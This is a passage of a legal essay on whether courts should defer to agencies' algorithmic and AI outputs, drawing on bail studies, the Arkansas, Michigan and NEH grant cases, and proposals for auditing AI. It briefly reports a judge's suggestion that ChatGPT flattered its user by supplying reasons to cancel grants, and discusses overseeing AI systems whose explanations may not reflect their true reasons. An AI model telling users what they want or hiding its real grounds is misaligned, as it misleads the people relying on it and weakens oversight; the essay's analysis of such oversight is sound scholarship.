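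On this account, an agency can give adequate reasons for a learned model's output without explaining the individual result. The agency describes the type of algorithm and its objective, then shows that the model meets that objective at least as well as the existing process. Coglianese suggests running the model on randomly selected cases that officials also decide as usual, and having a panel of experts examine the differences. He expects courts to defer to agencies that do this, relying on *Baltimore Gas* and on *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), in which the Supreme Court told courts to defer where a decision requires a high degree of technical expertise. He would still require the agency to show that it considered the main design options and that audits support its claims.

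The panel is important because no instrument measures how many hours of care Mrs Reed needs. If the agency judges the program only against its nurses' past decisions, a program that copies their mistakes will get an excellent score.

A reviewing court also has to make a different comparison from the one Coglianese proposes. If the program is more accurate than the nurses, the agency has a good reason to replace them. But that doesn't mean the program is more accurate than a judge who has spent a whole morning hearing evidence about one claimant, including evidence the program never received.

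### The bail study

The best-known evidence that software can outperform officials comes from bail, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested defendant until trial. New York City judges base that decision on whether they expect the defendant to miss court, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, and few official decisions depend so heavily on one prediction.

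In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York bail cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information available to the judges at the hearing. They then simulated a policy of releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The simulated policy also reduced violent crime, and it could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

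Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose the model recommends releasing a man whom the judge jailed. The researchers can look at released men with the same age, charge and record, but the judge may have seen something missing from the data, such as the man telling his lawyer that he planned to run. In that case, the released men's behavior is a poor guide to what he would have done.

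Kleinberg and colleagues partly get around this because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Their defendants are alike on average, so the researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have the model pick the ten riskiest to jail. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the model chose better, and the researchers didn't have to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved if released. This method can test jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released, but not releasing people whom every judge would have jailed. The headline figures include some of those releases, so they depend on estimated outcomes and are less secure.

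Judges may also care about things the model does not predict. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted the risk correctly but thought jail too harsh, for example because the defendant was a single parent charged with shoplifting. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several kinds of crime and the effect on racial disparities, which addresses some of these other aims but cannot cover all of them.

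Rambachan (2024) addresses this problem in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* by working out when a researcher can tell that a decision-maker has predicted badly. Courthouse News reports his estimate that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes about risk. The true share could be much higher, but the finding is more modest than the simulation's headline figures might lead people to expect.

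The simulation also assumed that judges would follow the model's recommendations. The University of Chicago Crime Lab later built an algorithm for New York (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021). New York judges can ignore their pretrial tool, and a study covered in Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* found that they were more likely to ignore its recommendations of release when the defendant was Black.

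Anyone who argues for deference on grounds of accuracy has to show that the particular tool is accurate. The evidence above does not carry over to other software just because it does a similar job. American courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial risk score, for more than a million defendants, yet according to *Psychological AI* it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

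### The argument from track record

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons a person would otherwise act on, because people do better by obeying it than by working things out for themselves. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. If a doctor is right about rashes more often than you are, and you sometimes go with your own opinion instead, you will be wrong more often than if you always defer to the doctor. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the extension of this argument to machines "AI preemptionism", the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons, not just add to them.

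To see how strong the argument is, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a human reviewer gets 80 right. Their errors are independent, so the reviewer is no more or less likely to be wrong when the system is wrong.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 72 | 18 |
| **System wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The system and the reviewer disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of them, or 69%. A reviewer who never overrides the system makes 90 correct decisions, one who overrides it at every disagreement makes 80, and one who tosses a coin at each disagreement averages 85. Partial deference of this kind is worse than full deference, as Raz and Zagzebski would expect.

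Overriding can still help if the reviewer chooses well. Overriding one of the 8 errors gains a correct decision, and overriding one of the 18 correct outputs loses one. The reviewer therefore increases the number of correct decisions only if they are more than 2.25 times (18 ÷ 8) as likely to override one of these errors as one of these correct outputs. A reviewer who overrides 6 of each corrects 6 of the system's 10 mistakes but leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged.

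Replacing your own reasons with the system's judgment and weighing the two together can lead to the same decision but different degrees of confidence. A reviewer who knows only these accuracy rates should side with the system either way. But a reviewer who sets their own view aside will think the system 90% likely to be right, while one who counts the disagreement as evidence will put the likelihood at 69%. Either figure is enough in a civil case, where a party usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, but the difference should matter a great deal to a criminal court.

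The argument for replacing one's own view with that of a more accurate decision-maker is weaker when the answer is a number. Suppose a program's estimate of the hours a claimant needs is typically off by 3 and a nurse's by 6, with independent errors and no tendency in either to go too high or too low. The best estimate gives the program four times the nurse's weight, because the weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the typical errors. If the program says 25 hours and the nurse says 35, the best estimate is 27. Estimates made this way are typically off by about 2.7 hours, which is better than the program alone. A simple average would give 30, and its typical error of about 3.4 hours is worse than the program's. A less accurate opinion can therefore improve the answer if the reviewer gives it the right weight, which requires someone to have measured both error rates.

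### Shared errors and private information

The system's and the reviewer's errors are often not independent. If both rely on the same mistaken form, both may get the case wrong for the same reason. If the system is still 90% accurate and the reviewer 80%, but both are wrong in 8 of 100 cases instead of 2, then the system alone is wrong in 2 cases and the reviewer alone in 12. The system is therefore right in 12 of their 14 disagreements, and overrides improve accuracy only if the reviewer is more than six times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one in those cases.

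Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. With independent errors, the reviewer and the system are both wrong in 2 of the 74 cases where they agree (under 3%). With the shared errors, they are both wrong in 8 of 86 (more than 9%). An agency that cites a caseworker's agreement to defend its program should have to say whether the caseworker looked at anything besides the program's inputs.

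Reducing the overlap in errors would help, but the reviewer's general opinion would still be no better than the system's. Even if the two were never wrong about the same case, the system would be wrong 10 times and the reviewer 20, so the system would be right in two thirds of their disagreements.

Private information makes a bigger difference. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 cases the reviewer has visited the claimant and learned something that the program was never given. In those 10 cases, the reviewer is right 9 times and the system 6 times. In the other 90, the system is right 84 times and the reviewer 71, so overall the system is still right 90% of the time and the reviewer 80%. If the reviewer decides the 10 cases and leaves the rest to the system, 93 of the 100 decisions are right. The less accurate reviewer can improve on the system's results without any general talent for spotting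 errors, because they only need to know which 10 claimants they visited.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done alone at the same release rate. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. In surveys, the more accurate judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. Extra information is therefore not enough, because much of it is noise. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* found that the ability to tell when a model would help was closely related to the ability to forecast well, so the people who most need the model may be the worst at knowing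 when to trust it.

### Lange's alternative

Lange accepts that some systems could count as authorities but rejects AI preemptionism. He thinks a system's good statistics lead users to assume it has already considered whatever they know, even when it hasn't. A program can also give a bad answer in the same form as a good one, without the hesitation or contradictions that may expose an unreliable expert. A doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with an unexplained output is left with no medical reasons, so she learns nothing and may lose the skill to notice when the system fails.

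A defender of preemption could answer that these are drawbacks of deferring and do not show that deferring makes people less accurate. That reply does not answer Lange's worry about unconsidered facts, because, as the ten visits show, those facts can make a reviewer's decisions more accurate. His point about lost reasons also matters especially in court, because a judge has to write an opinion that a higher court can examine, and "the program is usually right" gives that court very little to review.

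Lange proposes instead that an output should count as one reason among the user's others, which he calls a total-evidence view. In practice his rule is closer to preemption than that name suggests. The user defers by default to a system with an established advantage, but withholds or reconsiders deference if any of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
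- evidence suggests that the system has a systematic bias or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He thinks few current systems have earned deference by default, though narrow medical-imaging tools come close after rigorous clinical validation.

Lange wrote the rule for someone deciding what to believe, and a court would find some parts of it easier to apply than others. The condition about unconsidered reasons is the most useful. Mrs Reed says that her form wrongly records that she can get out of bed unaided. A judge can hear from her and her doctor, look at the form, and decide that point without understanding the program. If the complaint is that the program left something out, a list of its inputs will often settle the matter. The list may not be enough for a learned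 model with hundreds of inputs, because a fact nobody entered, such as a recent fall, may still show up indirectly in prescriptions and hospital bills.

A judge can also decide whether a case falls outside the validated domain, provided the agency kept a record of whom it tested the program on. The condition about bias and recurring errors is harder to apply, because each claimant sees only one output. Only someone with many outputs and the correct answers can see a pattern, and as the subpostmasters found, that is usually the other side. A court could apply this condition if it first ordered the agency to disclose its records of complaints, corrections and reversals.

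Courts would have the most trouble with the condition about a conflicting authority. Almost every claimant who sues will have a doctor's letter. If any qualified doctor counts as comparably reliable, a court would hardly ever defer in a contested case. A court that required the doctor to have a measured error rate as good as the program's would nearly always defer, because hardly any doctor has one. As a compromise, courts could ask whether the doctor examined the claimant on the disputed point, but then they are asking about private information again.

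Lange also doesn't say who must prove that a condition holds, because his account is about belief and didn't need to. If the claimant must prove it, his rule could work much like the English presumption. It would be fairer to make the agency, which has the files, prove the program's record and the kinds of cases it was validated for. The claimant would then have to show only what the program got wrong or left out about her.

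Even a well-established record may be a poor guide to the program's accuracy in the cases that reach court. Like Horizon's shortfalls, those cases are not a fair sample, because people are more likely to appeal when the program got their hours wrong. A program that is right about 90% of all claims could still be wrong in most appeals. A judge who wants to defer on grounds of accuracy therefore needs the program's record in disputed cases. The agency can start to collect that record by following Coglianese and Lehr's suggestion to hold off on cutting the benefit, offer a hearing, and count how often the hearing reverses the program's decision.

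## The case that automating a task forfeits deference

Critics of automation think courts should withhold deference when nobody at an agency understands the program it uses, even though a good record might persuade a judge to trust the program. Courts defer to an agency because it knows its subject and can adapt to circumstances, and an agency that hands a decision to a machine it can't explain or adjust is using neither its knowledge nor its flexibility.

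### Calo and Citron's argument

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, develop this view from the usual justification for having agencies. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, yet agencies govern much of American life. Courts have accepted this for practical reasons, and the argument builds on those reasons:

1. Congress may hand power to agencies because the world is too complex and changeable for a legislature to manage alone, while agencies can build up expertise and respond flexibly.
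2. Courts defer to agencies for very similar reasons.
3. Agencies increasingly use systems in which they have no expertise, and which leave almost no room for discretion, individual treatment or giving reasons.
4. Officials who can neither understand nor adjust a system exercise neither expertise nor flexibility when they act on its output.
5. The more an agency relies on such systems, the weaker its claim to deference becomes, and eventually its claim to hold the power at all.

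Calo and Citron care most about the end of the fifth step, the threat to agencies' legitimacy. They recommend that agencies choose technology that adds to their expertise and flexibility, and they don't want to abolish agencies or ban software. A judge in a single lawsuit needs to conclude only that the output in that case deserves no special respect.

Calo and Citron wrote before *Loper Bright*, so their argument now matters mainly for questions of fact and policy, which still cover most of what a benefits program does.

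The fourth step is close to Ray's condition that an agency must actually have used its expertise, but it adds flexibility, which a record of accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose Mrs Reed's sister, who cooks her meals, dies. A nurse who hears about it can add hours the same day. If the questionnaire has no question about who cooks, the program can't account for the change, and if a vendor controls the code, the agency may have to renegotiate a contract before it can add the question. The program could have an excellent record on last year's claimants and still give Mrs Reed too few hours.

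### Arkansas and Michigan

Mrs Reed's case is invented, but a very similar one occurred in Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses visited disabled residents at home to assess how much care they needed. The state's Department of Human Services then hired a software company to automate the assessment, hoping to save money. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Calo and Citron describe an amputee who lost hours because the system recorded that he had no "foot problems". Nearly half the recipients were worse off, and some severely disabled people spent hours alone without access to food, a toilet or medicine.

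The best evidence for the fourth step comes from the court hearings, where officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed errors the claimants' side found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find them. It is hard to see what a judge would be deferring to. Even if the department knew a great deal about home care, as its lawyers could argue, it had not used that knowledge to set anyone's hours.

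The claimants, however, could win under ordinary procedural law, without a rule about forfeited deference. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order that temporarily protected the plaintiffs from the cuts. It thought they would probably show that the agency had failed to give the public proper notice of the new method. A state that gave proper notice of an equally bad algorithm would have survived that challenge, and the question of deference would then have mattered.

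Colorado's benefits system shows how much policy programmers can make when they write code. Calo and Citron report that the system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. It ended the Medicaid coverage of breast cancer patients using income and asset limits that no law authorized, and it made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars. Most such errors come from programmers' mistakes or inattention, but the programmers were still making policy, a power the legislature had given to the agency and not to them.

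From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It compared claimants' reports with their employers' and flagged the differences. It also spread a person's earnings evenly across a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them across a year, which could make an honest claimant appear to have worked while drawing benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If no answer came, MiDAS could rule that the person had committed fraud without any staff reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, so a disputed $3,000 became a debt of $15,000 before interest.

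Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records says very little about intent. Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed the cases:

| Michigan fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | about 40,200 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | about 22,600 | 44% |

An earlier, smaller review of the automated findings put the error rate at 93%. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the people affected to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state later settled for $20 million.

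These figures count heavily against MiDAS, but they don't quite show that automation made the agency undeserving of deference. Officials who were involved in a case still got 44% of their findings wrong, and no judge should defer to findings with that error rate either. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, and staff were often working from the system's flags, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the officials helped.

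The third step of the argument, that agencies increasingly use systems they don't understand, is harder to establish. Calo and Citron cite a survey in which 64 federal agencies, 45% of those canvassed, were planning, piloting or using artificial intelligence or machine learning. This shows widespread interest, but an agency can understand the software it uses. Their detailed examples are mostly systems that failed badly enough to prompt lawsuits. These examples support withholding deference from similar systems, but they are much weaker evidence about programs that have never been challenged in court.

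### The humanities grants

A recent case involved a chatbot. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Outside experts and staff review each application, a council of private citizens advises on it, and the agency's chair decides. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grantees sued, and documents and depositions revealed how the government had chosen the grants. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

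President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The agency's own staff rated its recent grants for their connection to DEI and related subjects. In March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body Trump had set up within his own office. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of awarding grants or judging scholarship. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words like "immigrants", "tribal" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

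He then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that the staff had not linked to DEI. He pasted in each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to begin with yes or no and to explain the answer in under 120 characters. Fox never defined DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

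Asking whether a project relates "at all" to DEI, without defining DEI, invites a yes. ChatGPT classified a whaling museum's project as DEI because the museum wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, and the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It also classified a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments as DEI, for no identifiable reason. A discussion series about Chinese American veterans counted as DEI, but one for veterans in West Texas did not. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the question alone could explain many of the odd answers.

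Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, did not know the answers came from ChatGPT. He wrote to Fox that the agency should keep funding projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE wrote the termination letters, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them. It had listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

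### What the court decided about ChatGPT

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. She held that once officials act on an AI system's labels, those labels count as the government's own under the Constitution.

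Holding an agency responsible for its program's output stops it from blaming the software, but doesn't establish that automation forfeits deference. If anything, it suggests that using a machine leaves the agency's legal position unchanged, so the agency could ask for whatever deference its own decisions normally receive. The critics must also show that nobody at DOGE exercised any judgment about the answers. McMahon found that nobody did, but she used this finding to show that the answers belonged to the government.

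She decided the case on three grounds, which CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports correctly:

- The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because the government penalized grantees for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for a perceived association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because the government used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants.
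- They were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the officials' legal powers, because Congress had given DOGE no authority over the grants.

The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* mentions that the plaintiffs had also claimed the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. Judge McMahon did not decide that claim. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal trial courts can hear challenges to cancelled grants under the Administrative Procedure Act, and McMahon saw no need to resolve this because the plaintiffs were winning the same remedy on other grounds. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a one-line answer from a chatbot can count as an agency's reasoned explanation, which is the question that matters most for deference.

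Under the third ground, the unlawful delegation was the transfer of the decision from the agency's chair to two DOGE employees, not the use of an automated system. The transfer would have been just as unlawful if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application by hand. The constitutional claims also left little room for deference, since courts examine racial classifications and viewpoint discrimination very closely, whoever makes the decision. McMahon added that the government's use of protected characteristics would fail even the most lenient constitutional test, which requires only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

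An earlier ruling in the same case may be more useful to people challenging other systems. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT or how anyone had selected the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to add whatever the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the prompt and ChatGPT's answers. A court can't defer to reasoning that an agency has left out of the record, and a claimant in Mrs Reed's position could ask for her program's inputs and rules on the same basis.

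The order requires the government to withdraw the termination letters but not to pay the grants immediately. It doesn't bind other judges because it came from a trial court, and a court of appeals could disagree with the "chosen instrument" reasoning.

### Discretion in employee-benefit plans

American law has something close to a forfeiture rule in disputes over the health and disability plans that private employers provide. When a plan refuses a claim, the employee can sue under ERISA, a federal statute. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the judge should decide such a case *de novo* unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to determine eligibility or interpret the plan's terms. If it does, the judge asks only whether the administrator abused that discretion. Employers and insurers responded by writing discretion into their plans.

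Here deference comes from a document, so a judge can check who is entitled to it. In *Rodriguez-Abreu v. Chase Manhattan Bank* (1993), a federal appeals court reviewed a refusal *de novo* because the plan gave discretion to one set of people and someone else had made the decision without a valid delegation. The person named must also use the discretion. In *Gilbertson v. Allied Signal* (2003), an administrator missed the deadline for deciding an appeal, which counted as a refusal under the rules then in force. Another federal appeals court held that the administrator's silence was not an exercise of discretion and earned no deference.

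Suppose a health plan requires a doctor to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, but a program decides instead. The insurer can lose deference either because the program isn't the decision-maker named in the plan or because the doctor exercised no discretion.

Cigna, a large health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the procedure on a claim matched a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* allege that when the two did not match, Cigna's doctors rejected claims in batches without opening the patients' files. The plaintiffs cite ProPublica's reporting that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

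Cigna denies that the system works as the plaintiffs describe. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool with no artificial intelligence, speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap tests, and cannot deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. A review after treatment cannot prevent that treatment, but the patient can still be left with the bill.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the lawsuit but let the claims for breach of fiduciary duty proceed. An administrator with a fiduciary duty must act in the interests of the plan's members. The plans called for a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its process satisfied this term. The judge thought the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Cigna's reading of the plans was an abuse of discretion. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are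 true, so the ruling doesn't establish how PxDx worked or what Cigna's doctors did.

Even if the plaintiffs win, an insurer could try to avoid the result by rewriting its plans to let software decide. That might answer the objection in *Rodriguez-Abreu*, since the plan would authorize the program. The objection in *Gilbertson* would be harder to avoid by rewriting the plan, because a program that matches codes against a list exercises no discretion when it refuses a claim. Whoever drew up the list may have exercised discretion, but did so without considering the patient.

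### Whether an automated output is a decision

An Australian tax case raises a more basic problem. Mr Pintarich owed a large tax debt, including interest. After he discussed it with an official, the tax office sent him a letter in 2014 agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office later told him he still owed interest. A computer had generated the letter from a template after an official entered some details, and the official had not checked what it said.

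In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The letter looked like a decision to waive the rest of the interest, but no official had reached that conclusion, so no decision bound the tax office. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the law's idea of a decision had to adapt to automated systems, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them in a formal letter.

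This ruling hurt the taxpayer, although opponents of deference to machines could use it to argue that a court can't defer to a decision that doesn't exist. The tax office chose the template and sent the letter, then escaped the consequences because no person had considered the matter. The ruling could also make an agency harder to sue, since Australia's main judicial review statute lets people challenge "decisions". If Mrs Reed's letter were not a decision, her old 40 hours might still stand, or she might have nothing to appeal against.

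Several Australian statutes, including the social security law, avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official. The effect is similar to that of the "chosen instrument" reasoning, because the agency is responsible for the output. But this legal fiction doesn't give the official any knowledge of the case. A legislature can declare that the Secretary decided on 25 hours even if nobody assessed Mrs Reed. Critics of automation should therefore want courts to attribute the output fully to the agency, but not to assume that any expertise went into it.

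### Instruments and contractors

The obvious reply is that agencies have always relied on tools and other people. A mine inspector trusts a gas meter without understanding its circuits, and an environmental agency sends water samples to a private laboratory. Nobody thinks they forfeit deference by doing so. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court said that the official who decides a case must consider the evidence, but accepted that assistants may sift and analyze it first. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agencies may not hand decisions to outsiders without permission from Congress, but may use outsiders to gather facts and give advice.

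This reply defeats any rule that automation by itself forfeits deference. It also shows that officials can't be required to understand their tools completely, because almost nobody does. But the mine inspector knows which gas her meter detects, over what range, when it was last calibrated and what a faulty reading looks like. She also decides how to act on its readings. If "understanding" in the fourth step of Calo and Citron's argument means this kind of knowledge, the reply doesn't refute that step.

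Choosing a tool can take expertise too. Arkansas based its system on an assessment method that academic researchers had developed. A department that compared several such methods and picked the best one for its claimants would have used its knowledge of home care, and that would be a good reason to defer to its choice of method. It would be a weaker reason to defer to the hours the software calculated for one person, since the vendor might have programmed the method wrongly. In Arkansas, the software mishandled cerebral palsy, and the department hadn't noticed.

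Checking the tool's results supports deference to them much more directly, and it often requires no technical skill. Michigan's agency could have telephoned 100 of the people MiDAS had accused. With an error rate of 85%, about 85 of the accusations would have been wrong, and the problem would have been obvious within a week. Fox needed only to read the row about the whaling museum. Officials who make no such checks can't claim that they were supervising an instrument, though those who do might earn back some deference, depending on how good the checks are.

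Contractors also differ from most software because officials can question them. If a laboratory reports an implausible level of lead, the agency can ask the chemist what happened and have the sample retested. Arkansas officials who asked how their system had reached a figure got no useful answer from anyone. An agency could fix some of this by requiring the vendor, by contract, to explain disputed outputs and correct errors quickly. Calo and Citron's objection would then be much weaker, because officials would regain some ability to understand and adjust the system.

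A rule that penalized only full automation would also be easy to evade, since an agency could pay somebody to sign the output. The termination letters for the humanities grants carried the acting chair's name, and Cigna's refusals went out under doctors' names. So a judge would have to ask what the signer knew and did. It wouldn't make sense to deny deference to a program but automatically grant it to a nurse who spends four minutes on each file.

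If the agency forfeits deference, the judge hears the evidence about Mrs Reed and decides how many hours the law entitles her to, giving the program's figure only the weight that its stated reasons deserve. The agency can still win the case, because if it shows that it counted her needs correctly and that other claimants with the same needs get the same care, the judge may well arrive at 25 hours too.

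## The case that deference must be earned by testing

A judge who withholds deference has to decide each claimant's hours afresh. That makes sense if nobody knows whether Mrs Reed's program is any good, but it seems wasteful if the agency spent a year checking the program against careful assessments by nurses. On a conditional view, an agency neither gains nor loses deference by handing a task to a machine, and the output deserves weight only if somebody has shown that the system does that particular task reliably.

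### Agencies as a model for AI systems

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) compares AI systems with government agencies. An agency usually knows more about its subject than the Congress that created it or the courts that review it. It may also drift from its purpose, for example because the industry it regulates gains influence over it. An advanced AI system can present both problems. It may be better at a task than the people who check its work, and they may be unable to tell whether it is pursuing their goals.

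Caputo is mainly interested in using AI to govern AI. In one of his examples, a company asks a model to propose how capable its systems can become before the company must run a full safety evaluation. He suggests the model could do the research under clear instructions, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal.

American law deals with expert agencies largely by making them follow procedures that outsiders can check. A judge may not know the right limit on soot, but can tell whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons. Caputo thinks overseers could hold AI systems to the same requirements, confine them to specific tasks, and make them consider public comments.

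The comparison shows that overseers can be useful even when they know less than those they oversee. But the same procedures may not work as well on software. Officials who write down their reasons know that a hostile lawyer will read them and that a false statement could lose them the case or their jobs. A program has no job to lose, and researchers disagree about whether a model's explanations give its true reasons. Caputo hopes that methods of examining a model's internal workings will eventually give overseers a better view of its decisions than they have ever had of an official's.

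Software is much easier to test, however. An agency can run 10,000 old claims through a program over a weekend, then change one answer on each form and run them again, which would be impossible with a nurse.

### Reasons and actual grounds

Arbitrary-and-capricious review already gives federal agencies some reason to test their programs. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which the Supreme Court decided in the same month as *Baltimore Gas*. The government had required new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. Carmakers planned to meet the requirement almost entirely with automatic belts, most of which people could easily detach. The responsible agency decided that the belts might therefore save few lives and dropped the whole requirement.

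The Court held that this was arbitrary. Even if the agency was right about the belts, it had given no reason for not simply requiring airbags, which it believed were effective. A decision is arbitrary if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, relied on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

If Mrs Reed's agency is federal, it has to show a rational connection between her needs and the number of hours the program produces. If the program uses fixed rules, the agency can explain why each answer adds or removes hours. It may have no such explanation for a learned model, in which case the best evidence of a connection is probably a test of the model against careful assessments.

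Courts have rejected methods whose results don't match reality. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the Environmental Protection Agency had used a laboratory test to predict how much poison would leak from treated waste left by aluminum smelting. Far more leaked at the disposal site than the test predicted. Despite the agency's expertise in chemistry, a federal appeals court held that it was arbitrary to keep relying on the test for this waste.

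A second rule, as Caputo puts it, is that agencies must give their true reasons and may not make up plausible ones afterward. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock while the company was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange it for shares in the new company on the same terms as other holders, because it thought earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court disagreed about those decisions, and it would not uphold the order on other grounds that the Commission's lawyers offered but the Commission had not used. The Commission then reached the same result by relying on its own experience of reorganizations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

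Suppose a caseworker cut Mrs Reed's hours to 25 because that was the number on the screen. Under *Chenery*, the agency can't defend that decision by sending a nurse to her home after she sues and reporting that 25 was about right. It can withdraw the decision and make a new one based on the nurse's visit. The same should apply to tests of the program, because an agency that ran them only after the lawsuit began couldn't have relied on them when it made the cut. An agency that wants credit for testing therefore has to test the program before using it.

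*Chenery* also makes it risky for an agency to justify a learned model's output with reasons that played no part in producing it. The agency's real reason for following the model may be that the model had been right in 92% of similar cases. A judge can check that reason, even though it is the same for every claimant. It isn't settled whether it would be enough under *State Farm*, and the court that ruled on the humanities grants did not decide the related question about ChatGPT's one-line answers.

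### Caputo's deference to audit

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes rules that would give testing a formal place in judicial review. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classified 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo thinks agencies face a trap, because the more capable they become, the harder it is for outsiders to understand and control them. He quotes Justice Stevens, who said during the deliberations over *Chevron*, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," but a judge's confusion is not evidence that the agency is right.

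Caputo's first proposal is a "Model and System Dossier", which would join the record that a court reviews. It would document the purpose and versions of each AI system an agency used in a decision, and how the agency evaluated and monitored that system. The dossier for Mrs Reed's program might contain the agency's instructions to the vendor, the results of tests before launch, later complaints and corrections, and a note of which version produced her 25 hours. A dossier would have helped in the humanities case, where the government's first record did not mention ChatGPT.

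The second is a "material-model-change trigger". Agencies generally have to notify the public and invite comments before they amend a rule, but a software update can change who gets what without anyone amending the text. Under Caputo's proposal, an agency would need new process when an update amounts to amending the rule the system applies.

To find out whether an update is that important, Mrs Reed's agency could run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past claims. The update probably corrected a minor fault if 40 claimants gain or lose an hour, but the agency has changed its policy if 3,000 people lose an average of five hours. It would have to look at individual changes as well as the average, because taking five hours from 1,500 people and giving five hours to another 1,500 leaves the average unchanged.

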